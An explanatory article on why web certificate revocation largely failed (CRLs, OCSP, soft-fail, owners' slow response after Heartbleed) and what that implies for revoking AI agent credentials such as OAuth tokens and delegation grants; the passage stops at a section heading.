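# What the failure of web certificate revocation teaches about revoking AI agent credentials

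## What are certificates, agent credentials and revocation?

A digital credential is data that one computer uses to show another who it is or what it may do. Most credentials have an expiry date. Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before that date, usually because someone has stolen it or because its holder should no longer have the access it gives. Websites identify themselves with credentials called certificates, and for about two decades revoking them mostly failed to protect the sites' visitors.

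AI agents now carry credentials too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal, often by calling outside tools such as a database or a mailbox. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million "non-human identities" in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. The category includes ordinary scripts and services as well as agents. If millions of agents carry credentials that many separate services accept, can the people responsible withdraw those credentials in time? The web has faced the same problem publicly and at a very large scale, so its experience is a reasonable place to start.

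### A certificate in one HTTPS connection

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, the server sends its certificate, a signed file that binds a domain name to a public key. The server keeps the matching private key secret. A certificate authority (CA) checks that an applicant controls the domain name before signing the certificate. The web public key infrastructure (web PKI) consists of the certificates, the CAs that issue them, the browsers, and the rules browsers use to verify a website's identity.

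Geoff Huston of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reproduced a complete certificate in APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026). He obtained it for his own test domain from Let's Encrypt, the CA that issues the most certificates. It contains the domain name, a 256-bit public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and an address for revocation information. It is valid for 90 days, from 21 April to 20 July 2026. Let's Encrypt's signature covers all of this information.

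A browser that receives this certificate compares the domain name with the one the user asked for, and the two dates with its own clock. It verifies the CA's signature with the CA's public key. Browsers come with a limited number of CA keys, so the server usually sends further certificates in which one CA vouches for another, until the chain reaches a key the browser already holds. The server then signs part of the exchange to prove that it has the private key matching its certificate. The browser is the relying party, the party that decides whether to accept a credential. For an agent's credential, the relying party may be an API or a tool gateway, which checks the credential before passing the agent's call to a tool or data store.

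None of these checks requires contact with the CA. The technical standard for certificates, Cooper's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (2008), treats this as an advantage. Because anyone can verify the signature and the dates, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and stored on unsecured systems. But because the checks do not involve the CA, and revoking a certificate does not change the copies already in circulation, revocation needs a separate mechanism.

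### Why cancel a certificate early?

The most serious reason to revoke a certificate is a stolen private key. Even after the genuine server has a new certificate, the thief can copy the old one, which is public, and use it with the stolen key on another machine. If the thief can also divert a user's traffic to that machine, every check described above succeeds until the old certificate's end date. A CA may also have issued a certificate by mistake, or to someone who did not control the domain. Other reasons are mundane, such as a service closing or a company giving up a domain name.

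The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets revocation deadlines for these cases. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it obtains evidence that someone has compromised the private key, if the certificate's owner asks it to, or if the original check of domain control turns out to be unreliable. The CA has up to five days in most other cases, including misuse, inaccurate information and loss of the legal right to a domain name.

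Revocation is final. The Forum does not let CAs suspend a web certificate and later restore it, and CAs must list a revoked certificate in their revocation records until it has expired. An owner who wants to be trusted again needs a new certificate with a new serial number.

### Certificate revocation lists

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of revoked, unexpired certificates. Since the CA signs it, a CRL can travel over the same untrusted channels as the certificates themselves. Huston's APNIC article sets out five steps for a client that wants to check one:

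1. Find the address of the CRL in the server's certificate.
2. Download the CRL.
3. Verify the CA's signature on it, and follow the chain from that CA to a key the client already trusts.
4. Compare the CRL's dates with the current time.
5. Search the list for the certificate's serial number.

The client should refuse the certificate if its number is on the list. A missing number means only that the CA had not revoked the certificate when it made the list.

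Huston downloaded one of Let's Encrypt's CRLs in April 2026. It held 1,562 serial numbers, and a browser would have had to fetch them all to check a single site. The file probably covers only some of the certificates Let's Encrypt had revoked, because it includes a field that the CA/Browser Forum requires in partitioned lists and advises against in complete ones. It was issued on 22 April, and the next update was due on 1 May. During those nine days, a client could keep using its saved copy and miss any new revocations.

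A client can use a saved copy of the list for up to nine days, but downloading the list again can give it much more recent information. Huston fetched a second copy that was issued about 27 hours after the first. However, downloading a fresh list for every connection causes delay, and Huston reports that browsers typically did not use CRLs this way because users would not have tolerated the wait.

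### The Online Certificate Status Protocol

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a question about one certificate. Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, set out the current version. The client sends a request that identifies the certificate by its serial number and by hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the issuer's name and key. A server known as a responder, which the CA runs or authorises, returns a signed answer with one of three values:

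- *Good* means that the responder knows of no revoked certificate with that serial number. Under the protocol it does not even establish that the CA ever issued such a certificate, although the Forum's rules now tell CAs not to answer "good" for numbers they have not assigned.
- *Revoked* means that the client should reject the certificate. A responder may also give this answer for a number that the CA never issued.
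- *Unknown* means that the responder cannot determine the status, usually because it does not serve the issuer in question. The client may then try another source, such as a CRL.

Each answer also carries three timestamps. *thisUpdate* is the latest time at which the status was known to be correct, *nextUpdate* is the time by which newer information will be available, and *producedAt* is the time at which the responder signed the answer. Before accepting an answer, the client has to confirm that it concerns the right certificate, that an authorised responder signed it, that *thisUpdate* is recent enough and that *nextUpdate* has not passed. The client can reuse a cached answer until *nextUpdate*.

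An answer from March 2022 in Huston's article shows how the fields are used. Let's Encrypt had revoked the certificate on 8 March. The answer gives the status as of 16:00 on 13 March. The responder signed it 22 minutes later, and it stayed valid until 20 March. Clients could reuse the answer for a week, which did no harm because the status was already "revoked". A "good" answer with the same dates would have let a client keep accepting a certificate for up to seven days after its revocation.

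The protocol was designed to make the client wait for an answer before accepting a certificate. Browsers mostly accepted the certificate even if no answer came, which is known as soft-fail.

### Which method must a CA provide?

In July 2023 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make CRLs mandatory and OCSP optional for the CAs that browsers trust. The Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records 28 of 29 voting CAs in favour, along with the browser makers Google, Mozilla and Apple. Huston's statement that CAs need not publish CRLs is therefore out of date for these CAs, but it is correct for the general technical standard, which Cooper says does not require CRLs and leaves room for online methods instead.

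The change took effect on 15 March 2024 and remains in version 2.2.8 of the requirements, effective since June 2026. A CA must publish either one complete CRL or a set of partial CRLs that are together equivalent to it. It must issue a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even without new revocations, it must renew the list at least every seven days if all its certificates also point to an OCSP service, and every four days otherwise. Let's Encrypt has since stopped offering OCSP. The one general exception is that a CA does not have to revoke short-lived certificates, which have been limited to seven days since March 2026.

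The CA is responsible for these duties. The CA/Browser Forum sets no rule on whether a browser must check the information, and only notes that relying parties "should check" it.

### The revocation window

The revocation window is the time from the decision to revoke a credential until the last relying party stops accepting it. It includes the time the issuer takes to record and then publish the decision, and the time relying parties keep using older information.

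Under the Forum's limits, a CA has 24 hours after receiving evidence of a stolen key to revoke the certificate. A CRL or OCSP answer that it signed just before the revocation may remain valid for ten days. A browser that relies on either until it expires can therefore accept the certificate for about eleven days after the CA learned of the theft. Most browsers should reject it sooner, since few will hold a status signed just before the revocation.

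OCSP, like a CRL, reports a status that was true at some earlier time, even though the client asks at the moment of use. Cooper wrote in 2008 that any query would correctly reflect a revocation once the CA had accepted it, but responders may sign their answers in advance, and the Forum requires every answer about a website's certificate to be valid for at least eight hours. Huston describes OCSP as still in effect a CRL lookup, performed by the CA on the client's behalf. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, had already described both methods in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) as ways of getting "signed and timestamped statements" about a certificate.

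If a relying party never learns of the revocation, the window lasts until the certificate expires. Huston revoked his test certificate on 21 April 2026, about three and a half hours after its start date, and confirmed that it appeared on Let's Encrypt's CRL. He waited 48 hours and then visited the site with Firefox, Chrome and Safari. All three accepted the certificate. He tested only one certificate, and 48 hours is within the nine-day life of a saved CRL, so the test doesn't show whether the browsers would have learned of the revocation later or not at all. If they never learned of it, the window would have stayed open until the certificate expired on 20 July.

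Huston argues more generally that a certificate is a dated statement, since it records that the CA checked something on the day of issue. If revocation data only provides a more recent check date, a certificate with a shorter life does the same job without a second system. He compares short-lived certificates with the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, where every record has a time limit of hours or days, after which anyone holding a copy must fetch a new one.

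### Credentials that agents carry

An agent credential is any token, key or certificate by which an AI agent shows who it is or what it may do. The simplest is the API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Five agents in a sales department might all use the same key to a customer database. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password, uses two tokens. An access token gives access to the service, and a refresh token obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. When a coding agent such as Claude Code connects to a tool server, it receives an access token that might last 15 minutes, according to the software company Arcade. That connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, whose July 2026 specification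 requires the servers that issue its tokens to implement OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A workload certificate identifies one running process. If a company runs a thousand copies of an agent, each copy can receive its own short-lived certificate once an identity service has verified the process. A signed delegation token records a specific permission, such as letting a research agent write to one database until six o'clock. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, write such a grant as (*i*, *s*, *t*, *σ*, *τ*), meaning that issuer *i* authorises agent *s* to call tool *t* within scope *σ* until expiry *τ*.

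The definition of the revocation window applies to all of these, though the older information may now be in a tool gateway instead of a browser. Liu and colleagues divide revocation into stages. The issuer records the revocation and queues a signed message, the message arrives, and a receiver stores it. Each gateway then installs the refusal, and the last stage tests whether the agent's calls have stopped having effects. By this account, a gateway can still accept the agent's calls based on a saved copy of the grant after the issuer has recorded the revocation and the receiver has stored it. The window closes when the last such gateway refuses the calls.

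Expiry also limits how long an agent credential keeps working after someone decides to revoke it. If a gateway checks only the end date, a 15-minute access token stops working within 15 minutes of that decision, provided that the issuer also stops honouring the refresh token. Otherwise the agent can use the refresh token to get another access token. An API key may have no end date, in which case it works until someone deletes or replaces it.

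## Did issuers and owners revoke certificates when keys were exposed?

The revocation window opens when someone decides to revoke a credential. Without that decision, CRLs and OCSP will not show the certificate as revoked. On the web, the decision usually falls to the website's owner, who has to realise that a key may have leaked and ask the CA to revoke the certificate. Researchers can rarely check how well owners do this, because outsiders do not know when a key has leaked. The Heartbleed bug was an exception, because it put hundreds of thousands of keys at risk at once, on a publicly known date in April 2014.

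### What Heartbleed exposed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. A client can test such a connection by sending a "heartbeat" message, which contains some data and a number giving its length, and the server sends the data back. The faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct, so an attacker could send a single byte, give its length as about 64,000 bytes, and receive that much of the server's memory. Repeated requests could expose users' data and the server's private key. OpenSSL did not log heartbeat messages, so an owner could not tell afterwards whether anyone had stolen the key.

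The faulty code had been in circulation since March 2012. The OpenSSL project released a corrected version on 7 April 2014, the day the bug became public. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that up to 17% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable. Cloudflare, which runs web servers for other sites, at first thought that stealing a key from servers like its own would be extremely hard. It set up a vulnerable website and challenged people to try, and they soon succeeded, according to *Revoke the time is nigh* (2014) by the internet security company Netcraft. Netcraft said that more than 500,000 certificates urgently needed to be replaced and revoked.

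Installing the corrected OpenSSL stopped further leaks but did nothing about a key that someone had already copied. The owner also had to generate a new key pair, obtain a new certificate for it and ask the CA to revoke the old certificate, which might otherwise stay valid for years.

### How owners responded

Zhang and colleagues, led from Northeastern University, used roughly weekly scans of the entire IPv4 address space between October 2013 and April 2014 to identify 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains. They probed the servers for small differences in how encryption software behaves, which showed which ones had once run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL. This left 107,712 unexpired certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen.

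By 30 April, a little over three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced 26.7% of these certificates and revoked less than 13%. They had done much better at fixing the software, and only about 10% of the affected certificates were still on a vulnerable server. Most owners evidently knew about the bug and fixed the part of the problem they could see, which was the vulnerable software.

The delay was not simply a matter of needing more time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that were still unrevoked *x* days after the announcement:

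unrevoked share = 0.830 + 0.179 × e^(−0.073*x*)

The exponential term halves about every nine and a half days, so most of the owners who were going to act did so early. The curve flattens out at the constant, which implies that owners would never revoke about 83% of the certificates in response to the bug. The actual outcome was slightly worse, with 86% of the certificates still unrevoked and 70% not replaced after 16 weeks.

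Weeks after the announcement, owners of extended-validation (EV) certificates had still not replaced 67% of their vulnerable certificates, and had not revoked 87% or 88% (the paper gives both figures). For EV certificates, the CA also checks the identity of the organisation behind the site, so their owners might be expected to be more careful. They revoked faster than other owners at first, but the others caught up within ten days.

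Many owners replaced a certificate but left the old one valid. Researchers identified 36,781 replacements that were probably a response to Heartbleed, and owners revoked the old certificate in 40% of them. That was still far above the rate before Heartbleed, when owners revoked only 2–3% of replaced certificates within two weeks because most were about to expire anyway. About a fifth of the replaced but unrevoked certificates had at least two years left to run. In 4.1% of the Heartbleed replacements, the new certificate contained the same key as the old one, so the replacement gave no protection against a stolen key.

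Counts of revocations alone would have made the response look better. *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014) reported more than 80,000 revocations in the first week, but Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* gives 22,000 to 30,000 as the usual total for a single Monday, so many of the 80,000 may have been unrelated to Heartbleed.

People, rather than the CAs' publishing systems, were delaying revocation. When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the CRLs, 95% of CAs had signed a new list within the previous 24 hours, and they could have added revocations to each new list. The number of domains revoking certificates also dropped every weekend, even in the weeks just after the announcement. The data don't show how much of the delay came from website owners and how much from the CA staff who handled their requests.

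The researchers also asked a few system administrators what they had done, and received seven replies. The few who had both replaced and revoked their certificates did so within 48 hours. Others said that their servers held nothing sensitive, that the certificate was only for internal use, or that they had patched quickly and saw no need to do more. The last reason was mistaken, because attackers could have exploited the bug for two years before a patch was available. These replies are only anecdotal evidence, but they fit the measurements. Dumitraș (2014), a member of the team, concluded that many administrators did not understand the risk of replacing a certificate without revoking the old one, and that the manual process was "ill prepared for handling mass revocations". Some CAs also discouraged revocation. StartCom, for example, issued certificates for free but charged to revoke them,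 and continued to charge after Heartbleed.

### Revocation rates in ordinary times and after mass events

Studies of the web as a whole differ widely on how many certificates CAs revoke. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) used 74 internet-wide scans that found about 5 million valid certificates. *Let's Revoke* (Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, 2020) checked the status of 84.2 million certificates in March 2018. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) followed 49 million certificates that were due to expire between 2 March and 1 April 2020. Let's Encrypt carried out a mass revocation during that period.

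| Certificates counted | Share revoked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpired, before Heartbleed | about 1% | Smith and colleagues |
| Unexpired, peak after Heartbleed | nearly 11% | Smith and colleagues |
| Unexpired, March 2015 | 8% | Liu, Tome and colleagues |
| Unexpired, March 2018 | 1.29% | Smith and colleagues |
| Expiring March 2020, all CAs | 2.18% | Korzhitskii |
| Expiring March 2020, CAs other than Let's Encrypt | 1.50% | Korzhitskii |
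| Expiring March 2020, Let's Encrypt without the mass revocation | 0.35% | Korzhitskii |

The highest figures come from mass events such as Heartbleed. A revoked certificate stays in the count until it expires, which in 2014 could take years, so revocations prompted by Heartbleed still dominated the total in March 2015. Smith and colleagues consider 1–2% typical without such an event.

Certificate lifetimes also matter, because a longer-lived certificate has more time in which something can go wrong. Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, while many other CAs issued certificates for a year or more. Korzhitskii found that revoked certificates tended to have longer validity periods than the rest.

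CAs also differ in what they use revocation for. Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Issue(r)s*, combined Korzhitskii's data with records of certificates that websites had used and later replaced. They found revocation rates from 0.01% at cPanel, whose certificates come with web hosting software, to 17% at GoDaddy. In Korzhitskii's full data, five CAs had revoked more certificates than they had left valid, and one had revoked all of them. Rates like these probably reflect routine administration rather than stolen keys.

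For the same reason, a low revocation rate is not good news in itself. It counts only the revocations that CAs carried out, so it can be low even when many more were needed. Heartbleed is valuable evidence because researchers could estimate both how many certificates needed to be revoked and how many were.

### Deadlines and mass revocations

The CA/Browser Forum gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate if its key was stolen and up to five days for most other faults, but these deadlines start only when the CA receives the evidence or a request. Heartbleed left no trace of which keys attackers had taken, so a CA applying these rules could have waited for each owner to ask. The deadlines do not cover an owner who never reports the problem.

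Cost becomes an obstacle when thousands of certificates need revoking at once. After Heartbleed, Cloudflare hesitated to revoke its customers' certificates because it estimated that distributing a much longer CRL would cost $400,000 a month in bandwidth. It revoked them on 16 April, nine days after Heartbleed was announced. Zhang and colleagues found 19,384 Cloudflare certificates among that day's revocations, enough to distort their daily totals.

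In March 2020, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a bug in how it rechecked CAA records, in which a domain's owner lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for that domain. It ended up revoking 1.7 million. In Korzhitskii's data, Let's Encrypt had revoked about 773,000 of the listed certificates that expired during the month of the study, while another 297,000 expired without being revoked.

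Revoking the remaining certificates would have broken any site whose owner had not yet installed a replacement, at least for visitors whose browsers checked for revocation. The benefit would have been small, since Cerenius and colleagues say that the bug did not affect users' security. The case shows that a CA can leave more than a million certificates unrevoked at a fixed deadline when its subscribers are not ready. It does not show that Let's Encrypt would have done the same if the keys had been stolen.

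Subscribers can take a long time to stop using revoked certificates. Cerenius and colleagues found that websites were still using 7% of revoked certificates after the revocation date, some of them for years, and estimated the true share as at least 24%. The observed share was highest where the stated reason for revocation was a compromised key. The researchers could obtain revocation dates for only 3,768 certificates, none from Let's Encrypt, so the percentages may not hold for the web as a whole.

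It can also be hard to establish later what a CA did. Korzhitskii found that Let's Encrypt's OCSP service stopped reporting certificates as revoked within three days of expiry, as the rules allow. At 13 other CAs, the status of 589 certificates changed from "revoked" to "good" after they expired. Browsers reject expired certificates anyway, but these changes make it harder to hold a CA to its deadlines.

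Since 2014, rule changes have done more to limit the damage from a missing revocation than to make owners request one. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 39 months in 2015 to 398 days in 2020. Huston (2026) notes in *Revocation* that typical lifetimes were one or two years before Let's Encrypt began issuing 90-day certificates. If every site had used 90-day certificates in 2014, every certificate in use when Heartbleed was announced would have expired by 6 July. Expiry would have stopped someone with a stolen key only if the owner's next certificate used a new key, and before Heartbleed up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key.

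### Certificate authorities too big to revoke

An attacker who steals a CA's private key can create a certificate for any website. Revoking the CA's certificate stops this, but it also invalidates every legitimate certificate that depends on it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) describes some CA certificates as "too big to be revoked". In March 2013, a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates. Revoking that key's certificate would have made about a quarter of HTTPS sites unavailable, or available only to users who clicked through a security warning.

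Attackers broke into two CAs, Comodo and DigiNotar, in 2011. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and it went bankrupt. The Comodo certificate involved in its breach was not revoked. Mutton describes how Mozilla instead released new versions of Firefox that blocked some of the individual fraudulent certificates. Comodo later had about a third of the market, and Szalachowski and colleagues argue that revoking its root certificate would have cut users off from a significant part of the internet. Comodo's size may explain why it was treated differently, but two cases cannot show this, because the breaches may have differed in other ways. The Heartbleed data are consistent with that explanation. Of the 910 CA certificates that Zhang and colleagues examined, seven had been revoked, and only 60 of the website certificates in their sample depended on those seven.

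Szalachowski and colleagues proposed a way to revoke a large CA's certificate without breaking the sites that rely on it. Every certificate would go into a public log that records when it was added. If a thief misused a CA's key, the CA would find the first fraudulent entry and revoke its own certificate from that moment on. Browsers would still accept certificates logged before then. The CA would sign revocations with a separate key stored offline, so that the thief couldn't issue them. The scheme depends on someone spotting the first fraudulent certificate, since any that went unnoticed before the cut-off would remain valid. Google and Apple have required CAs to log new certificates since 2018, which meets part of the scheme's requirements, but Korzhitskii found in 2021 that no comparable public log of revocations had been adopted.

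A website's owner faces the same conflict on a smaller scale. Revoking a certificate that is still in use interrupts the owner's service, and in 2014 owners almost always installed the new certificate before revoking the old one. Most of the vulnerable certificates that stayed unrevoked belonged to owners who had not installed a replacement, so revoking them would have broken the owners' sites. But the risk of interruption cannot explain why owners who had already installed a replacement failed to revoke the old certificate 60% of the time. Revoking it would have protected their visitors, but their sites worked equally well whether or not they did.

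## Why did browsers accept revoked certificates?

Revoking a certificate protects a website's visitors only if their browsers detect the revocation and reject the certificate. For many years most browsers did not do this reliably. Complete revocation lists were too large to download, checking each certificate with the certificate authority caused delays, and browsers usually accepted the certificate if no answer came. An attacker could therefore get past the check by blocking the answer.

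### The size of the lists

A browser would have to download every CA's CRLs to know about every revocation in the web PKI. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) puts the full collection at several hundred megabytes. CAs add tens of thousands of certificates to the lists each day and remove a similar number that have expired, so any copy soon goes out of date. Schanck, who works for Firefox's maker, Mozilla, considers it too expensive to send users the full set even once per software update. The lists were already too large in 2014, when Netcraft put the total at more than 100 MB. Some took over a minute to download on a fast desktop connection, although the CA/Browser Forum expected CAs to respond within ten seconds.

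To check a site, a browser needs only the revocation list (CRL) that covers the site's certificate. For their 2015 study, Liu and colleagues at Northeastern University downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day for six months. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but these covered very few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a 51 KB list, and the largest list, published by Apple, was 76 MB. By comparison, an OCSP query and its response usually totaled less than 1 KB. CAs could have split their CRLs into smaller ones, but most used only a few lists. GoDaddy used 322, but its average certificate still pointed to a list larger than 1 MB.

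CAs paid to distribute these files, and a mass revocation could increase the cost within days. According to Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), revoking its customers' certificates increased the CRL of its main CA, GlobalSign, from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB. Downloads of the longer list added about 40 gigabits per second of traffic. Cloudflare estimated that this traffic would have cost $400,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $10 for each megabit per second. At Amazon's list prices, it would have cost about $953,000. GlobalSign did not receive such a bill, because Cloudflare carried most of the traffic itself and charged nothing extra. A CA without such a partner would have had to pay for the capacity or let its service slow down.

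Most of the computers downloading the list ran Windows, according to Cloudflare's *heartbleed revisited*. Chrome engineer Adam Langley suggests a reason in *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. The Windows certificate library used OCSP by default because it needed far less data, but fetched a CA's CRL once it had saved 50 OCSP responses for that CA's certificates.

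### How slow was OCSP?

Langley's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) reported that a successful OCSP check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. These checks delayed page loading, and some very slow ones raised the mean. A careful browser would also check the CA certificates in the chain, as Huston points out in his APNIC article, so one site could require several queries.

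*Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation* (Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, 2016) found that OCSP had become much faster. In 56 days of internet traffic recorded at the University of California, Berkeley, in the summer of 2015, the median time for 41 million OCSP lookups was 19 milliseconds, compared with 291 in a 2012 study. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to content delivery networks, which store copies of data on servers close to users and were answering 94% of the queries. A lookup typically took 16 milliseconds, while setting up the encrypted connection took 242, so users would almost never notice the lookup if a browser did both at the same time.

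Berkeley has a fast network, and Zhu and colleagues warned that people with slower connections might wait longer, as Firefox users did. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020), named after the system that later replaced most of these queries, reports that 9.9% of OCSP queries in a test version of Firefox reached the browser's one-second time limit between December 2019 and January 2020. Those users waited a full second without learning the certificate's status. Mozilla's 2025 *CRLite* article reports that OCSP queries delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds.

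These findings are compatible because the Berkeley figures mainly show how quickly answers arrived on a good network, while Mozilla measured users on many different networks and also counted queries that received no timely answer. By 2016, the typical delay was no longer a strong reason for well-connected users to avoid OCSP, but enough queries still went unanswered that browsers needed a rule for handling them.

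### Soft-fail and the attacker on the victim's path

A browser soft-fails if it accepts a certificate when it cannot obtain the revocation status, and hard-fails if it refuses the certificate. Langley tested the browsers of 2011 by sending their traffic through a small program that allowed HTTPS connections but answered every revocation check with an error. He reported on ImperialViolet that Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 also loaded the page and only removed its special marking for extended-validation (EV) certificates. Chrome 12 showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

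An attacker can cause the same errors deliberately. Suppose a thief has copied a bank's private key, and the bank has since installed a new certificate and asked the CA to revoke the old one. The thief can still attack a customer:

1. The thief gets between the customer and the bank, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point in a café. Without access to the customer's traffic, the thief cannot use the key to impersonate the bank.
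2. The customer's browser tries to connect to the bank. The thief replies with the revoked certificate and uses the stolen key to prove possession of it.
3. The browser sends an OCSP query to the CA. The query passes through the same access point, usually unencrypted, and the thief blocks it.
4. The browser receives no answer, soft-fails and accepts the certificate. The customer then types a password into the thief's page.

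The revocation check works in ordinary browsing, when there is rarely a revoked certificate to find, but fails during an attack. Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014), he applied the same reasoning to attackers at an internet provider and to states that control the cables into a country, because they too can intercept all of a victim's traffic, including the OCSP queries.

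Gibson Research Corporation, a critic of Chrome's approach, argued that saved CRLs made soft-fail checks useful. If a user had downloaded a CRL before the attack, the browser would already have a record of the revocation. Langley replied that browsers preferred OCSP, so most users would not have a saved list. They would rarely have a saved OCSP response for the old certificate either, since browsers would seldom check it after the site had replaced it. Langley added that CAs split their CRLs, so the user might have saved the wrong part. This point is weaker, because Liu and colleagues found that some large CAs used very few lists. RapidSSL had five for more than 600,000 certificates.

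### Attackers near the server and attackers who hijack DNS

Some attackers can intercept traffic to a website but not to the CA. They might be in the data centre that hosts the site, or they might hijack the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS) so that its name leads visitors to their own machine. The browser's OCSP query can still reach the CA, which answers "revoked". In 2011, Langley accepted that revocation would work against an attacker near the server, but by 2014 he was arguing that such an attacker could get around it too.

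The attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate. Browsers accept such answers from websites under a method called OCSP stapling, and they don't need to ask the CA if the answer carries the CA's signature and has not expired. Langley expected owners to discover and correct most DNS hijacks before the answer expired. Zhu and colleagues found that answers were valid for seven to ten days for 57% of certificates and for one to six days for another 38%. A saved answer therefore gives the attacker about a week or less, and only if the attacker saved it before the revocation.

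An attacker who controls the traffic to a site can also obtain new certificates for it. CAs check control of a domain by sending an email or looking for a particular page on the site, and the attacker can pass either test. This attack doesn't require a stolen key, so revoking the original certificate cannot stop it. If the owner discovers the new certificate and has it revoked, the attacker can get another from a different CA. Revocation checks could still shorten the useful life of each new certificate if the owner found it, and the public logs that CAs have had to use since 2018 make these certificates easier to find.

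Langley did recommend soft-fail checks for signed software. A criminal can email someone a malicious program signed with a stolen key without controlling that person's internet connection. A soft-fail check makes this attack harder because the criminal must also find a way to block the status query. The value of soft-fail therefore depends on whether an attacker who can use a stolen credential can also block the check. An attacker who steals an AI agent's token may be unable to block it.

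### Why browsers did not hard-fail

A browser that hard-failed would have stopped the thief in the café from impersonating the bank. The thief could still have prevented the customer from connecting, but could not have collected the password. But hard-fail would also have blocked many genuine sites.

Wi-Fi login pages were one common problem. Many hotel networks block all other traffic until the user has logged in on an HTTPS page. The browser cannot reach the CA to check that page's certificate, so a hard-fail browser would refuse to open the login page. Queries also go unanswered on ordinary connections. If Firefox had hard-failed at its one-second limit in the winter of 2019–20, about one in ten queries would have led to an error message. A longer limit would have caused fewer errors but longer waits.

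Hard-fail would also have made websites dependent on their CA's servers. In 2011, Langley considered what would happen if Verisign, then a major CA, were offline for six hours while it rebuilt its revocation database. Large parts of the web would stop working, and he feared that some site owners would give up HTTPS. Attackers could also cause an outage by flooding an OCSP service with traffic, which would make every site that relied on it unavailable to new visitors. CAs would have to pay for protection against such attacks, and Langley was unsure whether they could afford it.

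Liu and colleagues still preferred hard-fail. They thought it would better inform users of the risk and put pressure on CAs with unreliable services. They also noted that status answers can be copied, so CAs could use content delivery networks to handle the load. The Berkeley data show that many CAs were already doing this in 2015. Copies would keep sites available during a short CA outage and make it harder for attackers to take the service offline. They would not help with Wi-Fi login pages unless the network let the status queries through.

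Competition between browsers was another obstacle. Liu and colleagues observed that users would see a hard-fail browser as unable to open pages that a less careful browser opened. Each browser maker therefore had a reason not to be the first to adopt hard-fail. Firefox and Safari had settings for stricter checking, but users had to turn them on.

In February 2012, Langley announced that Google planned to disable online revocation checks in Chrome, though it had not decided how to treat EV certificates. He argued that the checks slowed down pages and revealed to CAs which sites people visited, while doing little to stop attacks. Chrome would instead receive a list of selected revocations through its update system. An attacker would have to block those updates continuously from the time of the revocation, but needed to block an OCSP query only during the attack.

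### Is a check that works 90% of the time worth having?

Members of the CA/Browser Forum debated revocation checking on their mailing list in March 2017, in an exchange reproduced in *Certificate lifetimes* (Wilson, 2017). Kirk Hall of Entrust Datacard, a certificate authority, asked browser makers to turn the checks back on. He was willing to let them keep soft-fail, which means accepting a certificate when the check gets no answer. He argued that even if 10% of queries received no timely answer, browsers could warn users about revoked certificates in the other 90%, which would greatly improve security.

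Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied by quoting Langley's seat-belt comparison. Robin Alden of the CA Comodo objected that a check that sometimes fails when needed is different from one that always fails then. An attacker in the same coffee shop as the visitor could block the query, but an attacker in the data centre hosting the website could not interfere with traffic between the visitor and the CA. Wilson of the CA DigiCert agreed with Alden that whether the seat belt holds depends on the type of crash.

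Hall's 90% describes ordinary browsing, in which queries fail by accident. During an attack, the rate depends on what the attacker can do. If *b* is the share of attacks in which the attacker can block the query, the largest share of attacks that the check can stop is:

0.9 × (1 − *b*)

If no attacker can block the query, the revocation check stops up to 90% of attacks, as Hall suggested. That falls to at most 9% if nine in ten attackers can block it, and to zero if all of them can, however reliable the CA's servers are. Cached "good" responses reduce these figures further.

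Nobody in the debate measured *b*. Langley believed that most attackers were close to their victims, which would make *b* high, but he gave no figures either. Alden's example shows that some attackers cannot block the query, so calling soft-fail checks worthless is an exaggeration. Hall's claim of a great improvement would require most attackers to be unable to block the query. That seems unlikely, especially since attackers who know about the check can choose a position that lets them defeat it.

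### What browsers did in practice

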